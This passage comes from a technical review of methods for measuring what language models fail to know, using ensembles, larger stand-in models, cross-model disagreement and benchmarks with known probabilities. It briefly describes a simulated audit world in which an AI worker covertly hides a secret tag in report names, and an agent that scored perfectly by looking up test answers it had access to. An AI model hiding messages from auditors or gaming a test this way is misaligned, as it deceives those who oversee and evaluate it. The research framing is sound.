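The probe's poor scores are weak evidence about probes in general. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained each probe on only 1,152 contexts and used another 384 to decide when to stop training. A linear probe has one weight for every activation, and a model with billions of parameters has thousands of activations per layer, so these probes had more weights than training examples. Ahdritz and colleagues had millions of tokens available, and their high scores were for the easier task of sorting positions into two balanced classes.

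Spread also has a built-in advantage. With r in place of p, the identity for pooling becomes

e(x) = spread + KL(r||pooled model),

where the spread is the uncorrected value. The spread is thus part of the quantity it is meant to predict. It also uses the predictions of every member, while the entropy and the probe each use one member to predict the average over all of them. Someone who runs a single model wants to know that model's own gap, and a fairer test for them would compare the three methods on a model outside the ensemble.

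For the character-level models, entropy predicted the gap better than spread did at every size. A likely reason is that such small models mostly miss the same patterns, which raises each model's entropy but doesn't increase the spread between their predictions.

These scores treat the stand-in's probabilities as the truth, so if the stand-in and every ensemble member have the same gap in their knowledge, a prediction of no gap can be scored as correct.

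### Several small models or one larger one

The same computing budget could go to a pool of models or to a single larger model as the stand-in. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared these options using DataDecide models. Two models of 371 million parameters had a pooled loss of 0.5594 nats per byte. A single model of 759 million parameters, trained on the same amount of data, had a slightly higher loss of 0.5650. But a 598-million-parameter model trained on more data, with about the same total computation as the pair, matched the pair's loss of 0.5594. The single models had not finished their planned training schedules, so this compares available checkpoints rather than the best possible models.

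In most of their comparisons on web text, the single larger model had a lower loss than the pair. Their fitted laws predict that pairs will eventually have the lower loss, but the model size at which this happens is very uncertain. The estimate is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member for DataDecide with equal training computation, and at least 2.9 trillion for Pythia with equal training data. A researcher who wants a stand-in for the true probabilities when measuring a small model today will therefore usually do better with a larger model, especially since good larger models are public and repeated runs of the same model are rare.

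### Why cheaper ensembles disagree less

Training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less is to train one model partway, copy it, and continue training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this late branching. They tested it on their character-level models by comparing each pair of copies with two models trained separately from the start. The table covers the five larger model sizes.

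| Training the pair shares | Computation saved | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 1.25% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 6% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 31% | 25–38% |

On the recent web text, the loss of spread closely followed

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)<sup>0.445</sup>.

By this formula, branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread while saving only a quarter of the computation. Branching with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82%, though that is later than any branch point tested. Copies that separate late also end up with similar weights. At the latest branch point tested, the correlation between the two models' final weights was 0.94 to 0.97.

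Low-rank adapters (LoRA) require even fewer resources. They leave the shared model's weights fixed and train small additions to some of them. Pairs of adapters added at the latest branch point kept only 9–18% of the spread of separately trained models. Their pooled predictions were also worse than those of a single copy whose weights had all continued training. The adapters therefore disagreed less but had more reducible loss, so it would have been wrong to treat their low disagreement as a sign of knowledge.

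These experiments used one starting model per size, and no model had more than about 170 million parameters, so the exact formula may not hold for large models. But the result is a reason for caution about any method that varies a single trained model slightly and treats the variation as its uncertainty. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use one such method in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. It estimates how much a token's probability would change if the model's weights changed slightly. The researchers tracked this estimate and two measures closer to entropy while models worked through mathematics and logic problems. All three helped predict whether the final answer would be correct, but the weight-based estimate did slightly worse than the other two.

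Researchers can also create disagreement artificially. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained late branches with a reward for differing from the original model, which raised the spread to 2.3–2.7 times its usual level. The members' average loss also rose, cancelling 93–106% of the added spread, so the pooled model hardly improved. Most of the extra visible uncertainty came from making one of the models worse. Young derives a related result for simple models that fit their training data exactly. Their disagreement depends on the size of the random initial weights, which the researcher chooses and which has nothing to do with how much the data leave unknown.

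### Models from different companies

Instead of training an ensemble, one can use models that different companies have already trained. Their tokens usually differ, so Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meanings of whole answers. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity s of two answers from these lists. For one model and a set of others, they compute

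- self-inconsistency = 1 − average s between the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average s between the model's answers and the other models' answers
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-inconsistency.

If a model always answers "Norway" and the others always answer "Sweden", and we give different countries a similarity of 0, the model's self-inconsistency is 0 and the other two values are both 1. The method detects a confident error that repeated sampling from one model would miss.

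Hamidieh and colleagues call self-inconsistency aleatoric and cross-model disagreement epistemic, but these labels don't match the definitions based on the true distribution. Suppose a model answers "Sweden" half the time and "Norway" otherwise, while the other models always answer "Sweden". Its self-inconsistency and total uncertainty are both 0.5, so its cross-model disagreement, which is the difference between them, is zero. The stand-in method would treat the same case as a clear knowledge gap. If the model answers "Sweden" 60% of the time, its cross-model disagreement is −0.08. Total uncertainty is therefore the more useful score.

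They tested it on five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. The table gives average AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Task | Self-inconsistency | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
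| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about research papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

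Total uncertainty did better on average for every task, but some of the large gains are less certain than they look. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, and the models got 91–97% right on CoQA and WMT16, so each model's AUROC on those tasks depends on three to nine wrong answers.

Taking more samples from the same model did not work as well as using several models. On TriviaQA, one answer from each of five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for 20 answers from a single model. Copies of one model with random noise added to the weights also gave smaller gains than models from different companies, which is consistent with the results on late branching. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the team tried many approaches that were more complex, but this simple one worked best.

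The other models don't have to be stronger than the target. On TriviaQA, total uncertainty also beat self-inconsistency when the target was Qwen2.5 32B and the others had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. This is an advantage over the stand-in method when no larger model exists. But disagreement with weaker models can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and including the others' answers lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

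The method helps least where many different answers are acceptable, because good models then disagree with each other too. Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement worked best on tasks where the models answered the same questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks. On such tasks, the right answers resemble each other while the wrong ones vary. The method suits running text poorly, because many continuations are usually acceptable. It also fails when the models share a mistake, and the research on correlated errors showed that this happens often.

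### A larger model as the judge

Hamidieh and colleagues used another large model, Llama 3 70B, to decide which answers were correct. It compared each answer with the reference answers and gave it a score from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.5, or above 0.9 for translations and summaries.

The judge also stands in for something else, a human marker. Its task is much easier than estimating the true probabilities of the next token, because it has the reference answers and only has to recognise a match. It is also instructed to ignore its own knowledge. GPT-4o agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 answers, and a manual check favoured GPT-4o on the other two. In a separate check of 100 answers to trivia and misconception questions, people disagreed with the judge less than 6% of the time.

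Summaries are harder to judge this way. A good summary can differ a lot from the reference, so a judge that requires a score above 0.9 may mark it wrong. By this standard, the five models' summaries were correct only 12–48% of the time. Some of the summaries marked wrong may have been acceptable but unlike the reference. If they were also unlike the other models' summaries, total uncertainty would appear to detect mistakes that weren't there.

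## What happens when the true probabilities are known?

A judge with an answer key can mark an answer right or wrong, but the key contains no probabilities. To check how close a stand-in r is to the true distribution p, researchers need cases where they know p or can estimate it without using another model's probabilities. They can get such cases in several ways, but each resulting case lacks some feature of ordinary text.

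| Source of the reference | What it provides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world with known rules | Exact probabilities | Real events and free text |
| Counts of how often a text collection states each answer | Estimated probabilities | A direct link to how often people would give each answer |
| Many people's guesses at the next word | Estimated probabilities, poor for rare words | The author's own choices, and facts the people don't know |
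| Prompts designed to have one answer or many | A label for each prompt | Probabilities |
| Several independent labels for each case | Averages over groups of similar cases | Scale, because each label costs money |

### Exact probabilities in a simulated world

ProbabilityBench, which Dai and colleagues released in October 2026, contains three simulated worlds. They cover the review of scientific papers, an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret, and companies that may default on their debts. For each world, the designers chose a set of factors, the probability of every combination, and a fixed rule that turns a combination into a yes or a no. A program draws a combination at random, hides some of the factors and writes the rest into a short memo.

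Different combinations can produce the same memo and yet have different outcomes. The true probability of a yes is

P(yes | memo) = P(combinations that give this memo and a yes) / P(all combinations that give this memo).

Adding up the probabilities over everything hidden is called marginalisation. The audit world shows how it works. An AI worker gives each report a name of 16 random letters. In half of the reports, it replaces one letter with a secret one-letter tag, at a position that depends on the type of report. The memo contains the name and the type of report, but only a range for the tag, such as a to h. Suppose the letter at the relevant position is h, and take 416 reports with tags in this range:

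- In 208 of them, the worker inserted the tag. The eight tags are equally common, so the letter is h in 26.
- In the other 208, the letter is random. All 26 letters are equally common, so it is h in 8.

An h therefore appears in 34 reports, and the worker inserted the tag in 26 of these, so the probability that a report with an h has the tag is 76.5%. A perfect predictor would still be uncertain, because an accidental h looks the same as a deliberate one. If the memo gave the exact tag, the probability would rise to 26/27, or 96.3%.

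Every visible factor has its own fixed phrase, so the memo contains exactly the information in the visible factors. Freer writing would look more natural, but it could hint at a hidden factor, which would change the true probability. The fixed templates therefore give up some realism to keep the probabilities exact. Restricting outcomes to yes or no does the same, since a model of running text has to divide its probability among tens of thousands of tokens.

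### How close 16 models came

Dai and colleagues tested eight ordinary language models and eight decision models, which return a probability instead of text. They gave each model 25 memos with their outcomes and asked it to estimate the probability of a yes for new memos, 300 per world in each of three runs. The score was the average KL(p||q). They clipped predictions to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep every divergence finite.

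OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence from the true probabilities for peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. These two had the highest list prices of the 16 models. If price is a rough guide to size, this slightly favours using larger models as stand-ins, but among the rest, higher-priced models did not consistently give better probabilities. Of the 14 results that no rival beat on both price and closeness to the true probabilities, ten came from decision models.

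More examples did not always help. In the peer-review world, going from no examples to 50 lowered the divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. For comparison, a predictor that ignores the memo and always gives the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, has a divergence of 0.52 bits, or 0.36 nats, because the entropy of the outcome is 0.80 bits without the memo and 0.28 with it. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than this predictor on average, although its results varied a lot between runs.

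These scores partly reflect how well a model infers an invented rule from a handful of examples. The gaps that matter in ordinary text come mostly from training, so a model could score badly here and still be a good stand-in for the true probabilities of ordinary text.

### Errors where there should be none

Knowing p also lets researchers test the measures used when p is unknown. One of these is multicalibration error, the largest mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies in any of a set of subgroups, with each mismatch weighted by how common its cases are. A subgroup might be theoretical papers with predictions between 20% and 30%. Dai and colleagues estimated this error for a predictor that outputs the exact true probabilities. The correct value is zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried.

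This happens by chance. In 100 cases with a true probability of 50%, the number of yeses differs from 50 by about four on average. In the peer-review world, some of the 540 combinations of subgroup and prediction range will be off by more, and the measure takes the largest mismatch. A small calibration error is therefore evidence against a stand-in only if the true probabilities would usually show a smaller one on a sample of the same size.

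Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the irreducible error by finding the most similar known case and checking whether its outcome is the same. In the peer-review and credit worlds, their estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases. With so many factors, the nearest case can still be quite different, and its outcome may differ for reasons that are visible in the data. The method then counts a lack of knowledge as chance, much as the "aleatoric-like" label does when the stand-in hasn't learned a fact.

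In ProbabilityBench, Dai and colleagues also let an AI agent write prediction programs with access to the test answers. One program for the credit world looked up the answers and got all 500 right. They calculated that its predictions would be right 96.1% of the time if the outcomes were drawn again from the true probabilities, compared with 97.5% for the best possible predictor. Similarly, memorising a passage makes a stand-in better at predicting the recorded words but worse at estimating p.

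### Counting how often Wikipedia states each answer

Tomov and colleagues estimated p for real questions with several right answers. They started from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and processed each question in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the question to ask for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and picked a keyword.
2. A search program went through 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia to find those with both the keyword and a candidate answer.
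3. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the fact. A passage that describes Steve Jobs as Apple's chief executive contains the right words for a question about Apple's founders, but doesn't answer it.
4. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages became its probability.

For the fire triangle, this produced 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or about 35%, 36% and 28%. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. The researchers measured a model's q by drawing 30 answers to each question from the model and grouping them by meaning.

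Entropy works on trivia because a model with a low average loss can't often be confidently wrong. For example, if the entropy of q is below 0.47 bits, the top answer has a probability of at least 90%, so the log loss is at least 3.3 bits when that answer is wrong. A model with an average loss of 0.5 bits can make such errors on at most 15% of all questions. If half of its predictions are this confident, at least 70% of those are right.

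When a question has several right answers, the log loss includes the entropy of p, so a low average loss is no longer the sign of a good model. An even split among all three components is nearly perfect, while a prediction of 90% for heat is a mistake even though heat is a correct answer.

Tomov and colleagues then measured how well common methods rank questions by KL(p||q). Their score works like AUROC, so random ranking gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B.

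| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across the six models tested, entropy over meanings scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia but 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*. Scores were higher on AmbigQA\*, where many questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods did worse than random, so a high uncertainty estimate tended to mean that the model was close to the true probabilities p.

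The probe results are less conclusive than the rest, because each probe on MAQA\* had only about 312 training examples.

Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion version of Gemma 3, the score for entropy over meanings rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Small models often give varied answers because they haven't learned any correct one, so their entropy still reflects missing knowledge. As a model learns the correct answers, more of its remaining entropy comes from choosing among them.

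### Are these counts the right probabilities?

How often Wikipedia states a fact can differ from how often people would give it as an answer. For example, a passage about the fire triangle probably names all three components, so it adds one to each count. Such passages make the counts nearly equal, even if most people asked for one component would say oxygen. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

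To check whether the counts were reliable, the researchers repeated them on two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar distributions for most questions. This is reassuring about the search method, but it doesn't show that mentions are the right thing to measure, since all three counts measure mentions. The researchers also found that models had a lower KL divergence on questions with higher counts. This supports the counts only weakly, because models learn more about common subjects however p is defined.

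Some counts are small, which adds noise. When the researchers allowed for large uncertainty in the counts, the score of entropy over meanings on MAQA\* fell further, from 0.55 to 0.50. The estimate of q is noisy too. An answer with a 5% probability is missing from 30 samples about a fifth of the time, and the researchers assigned missing answers 1%. If oxygen were missing for this reason, counting its 5% as 1% would add about 0.7 bits to the divergence.

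These doubts about the counts don't make the uncertainty measures more reliable, because a method that uses only q cannot tell a good spread from a bad one, whatever the exact frequencies are. The doubts matter more when the datasets are used to evaluate a stand-in, because a large KL(p||r) could come from errors in the counts rather than in the model.

### Forty guesses at the next word

People's guesses can serve as a reference for running text. In the Provo Corpus, about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short passages of news, fiction and other prose. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compared these guesses with words drawn from three models, using total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap).

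| Compared with people's guesses | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Another half of the same people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.76 |

The first row shows how coarse the reference is. Both halves come from the same group, but 20 guesses are too few to estimate a distribution over words accurately. Even with all 40 guesses, a word with a true probability of 1% is missing two thirds of the time.

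BLOOM has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested, yet it was only slightly closer to people's guesses. If those guesses were the true distribution, this result would count against the stand-in method. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) found a clearer benefit from size. It compared Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with people's answers to 3,085 sentence beginnings, each completed by at least 100 people. The larger models generally ranked people's answers more accurately, but even the best match, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, had a rank correlation of only 0.49. That model gave a probability of about 25% to words that 75% of people had chosen. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned*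 (2024) reports even larger underestimates, often by several orders of magnitude.

Part of the shortfall may come from the task, because the people knew they were completing a sentence in an experiment and the model's context did not include this. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people wrote "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp", all of which finish the sentence. A small Pythia model's third choice was "new", which is reasonable if more words follow.

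Guessing the next word also differs from writing it, because a writer knows where the passage is going and may choose a word that few readers expect. Ilia and Aziz treated people's guesses as probabilities, then compared GPT-2's and people's confidence in their top words with how often the writer had used those words. GPT-2 was off by 2 percentage points on average, and people were off by 14. They conclude that this measure of calibration is unreliable when several words would fit. The result could also mean that GPT-2 matches what writers write better than people's guesses do, which is what its training rewards. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the most common of 40 guesses tends to look more popular than it really is.

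Training experiments also suggest that predicting the original text and matching people's guesses are different targets. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) trained GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on part of the Provo Corpus. Training on the original passages left both models about as far from people's guesses as before. Training on the guesses themselves lowered Mistral's distance from 0.81 to 0.50 and GPT-2's from 0.61 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 between two groups of people. But Mistral then did worse on factual questions with a single answer.

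The most serious problem for measuring missing knowledge is that people lack knowledge too. If 40 people completed "Vänern is the largest lake in", some would guess Norway or Finland. The spread in their answers would come from ignorance, and a model that was certain of Sweden would look overconfident. There is evidence from another field that models' probabilities contain information that people's guesses lack. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) studied why models' probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than the frequencies of people's guesses do. They found support for three explanations: the models' probabilities are finer-grained, distinguish between words of similar meaning, and are accurate for rare words.

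### Prompts with one answer or many

If nobody can supply probabilities, it may still help to know which kind of uncertainty a prompt should cause. Ahdritz and colleagues wrote Wikidata prompts for this purpose but later abandoned them. They used pairs such as a book and its author, and kept a pair only if the reverse question, asking for a book by that author, had at least five answers in Wikidata.

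Wikidata's categories are very broad, which made it hard to write prompts that sounded natural in both directions. A prompt like "Stockholm is located in" also leaves the wording open, since "the" or "eastern" could follow as easily as "Sweden". Ahdritz and colleagues suggest using narrower categories, wording prompts more carefully, and removing prompts that a large model answers wrongly. Removing those prompts would mean relying partly on a larger model again to determine what is knowable.

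*Why Don't You Know?* shows that the approach can work for questions, with enough manual work. Each question has a version with one answer, a matched version with several, and a third version that lacks essential information. GPT-5 rewrote the questions, and people checked the results and searched for evidence that each single answer was correct. When essential information was missing, models rarely asked for clarification and usually picked an interpretation.

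The labels describe the questions, though, not a model's uncertainty. On questions that accept any of several answers, the models still gave a wrong answer or none 23–30% of the time, so these questions involve missing knowledge as well as a choice among valid answers. A label cannot separate the two, and it provides no number to compare with KL(r||q).

### Several labels for each case

Repeated labels can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without any assumption about the population. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024), a separate project from the stand-in study, gives an example in which a model looks at X-rays of broken bones and predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed. Either every such scan is ambiguous, or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish them. One doctor's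 opinion per scan produces an even split in both situations, but with two independent opinions, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

A higher-order predictor makes use of this. Instead of one distribution, it outputs several possible distributions with a weight for each. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same output, the true distributions occur with those weights. Its uncertainty then divides into two parts that match reality on average:

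entropy of the average distribution = average entropy of the true distributions + average KL from the true distributions to their average.

| True chance that a scan needs a cast | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every scan | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% for half, 10% for half | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% for half, 0% for half | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

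Ordinary calibration guarantees only the total. The stronger guarantee is still an average over the cases that share an output, so it doesn't show which scans are clear.

In practice, researchers group cases that receive similar predictions, collect k labels per case, and record how the k labels split. When k is small, these splits can misrepresent the true probabilities. If every scan has a true chance of 50%, two labels will both be "cast" a quarter of the time, both be "no cast" a quarter of the time, and differ half the time. Someone who took these splits for the true probabilities would calculate an average entropy of 0.5 bits instead of 1 bit, and wrongly attribute the difference to missing knowledge. With ten labels, this error shrinks to about 0.08 bits. Dai and colleagues also found in their simulated worlds that predictors that had learned the splits accurately could still be far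 from the true probabilities when k was small. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove that the error falls in proportion to 1/√k. They also show that two labels are enough if one measures uncertainty by squared error instead of entropy, because the rate of disagreement gives the average of 2p(1 − p).

The method is hard to apply to text because it needs so much data. One of their procedures needs an amount of data that grows with the number of possible labels raised to the power k. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 2, that number is already 2.5 billion. They mention that a large "teacher" model could supply unlimited labels, but the predictor would then learn the teacher's probabilities, and we would again have to assume that these can stand in for the true ones.

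### How to test a stand-in directly

A direct test needs three distributions for the same case: the reference p, the target q and the stand-in r. Tomov and colleagues come close to it. They compared Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters against the Wikipedia counts, and the larger models had a lower average KL divergence from those counts. Instruction-tuned models did much worse than base models because they usually gave the same answer every time. This supports using a large base model as the stand-in. The remaining step is to compute KL(r||q) for each question, with the 27-billion-parameter model as r and the 1-billion-parameter model as q, and see whether it is large for the same questions as KL(p||q).

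ProbabilityBench would allow the same comparison without doubts about p. Take the audit memo with a true probability of 76.5%, and suppose the target gives 50%. Its true gap is 0.21 bits, but the measured gap depends on the stand-in:

| Stand-in's probability | Measured gap, KL(r\|\|q) | True gap, KL(p\|\|q) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 76.5% | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |
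| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |

Over thousands of memos, such a comparison would show whether the stand-in's errors cancel out, and whether it identifies the right cases even when it gets the size of the gap wrong. It would not test the original entropy labels, because they require a target entropy of at least 2 bits and a yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit.

A stronger version would train the models on the simulated world instead of showing them a few examples. Researchers could generate a large collection of memos, each followed by its outcome, and train a small and a large model on it from scratch. They could also create the known problems on purpose. Leaving one type of report out of the training data would give both models the same gap, and repeating some memos thousands of times would make the large model memorise their outcomes. In each case, researchers could use the exact probabilities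 to measure how far off KL(r||q) was.

A language model can also generate running text with known probabilities. If it draws every token from its full next-token distribution, that distribution is p by construction. Researchers could have one model write articles, use two smaller models as the target and the stand-in, and compare the measured gap with the true one at every token. The articles would lack whatever the writing model had failed to learn about human prose, so the test would probably be easier than the real task. The stand-in should also come from a different model family than the writer, since related models may share biases that make the stand-in look better than it would on human text.
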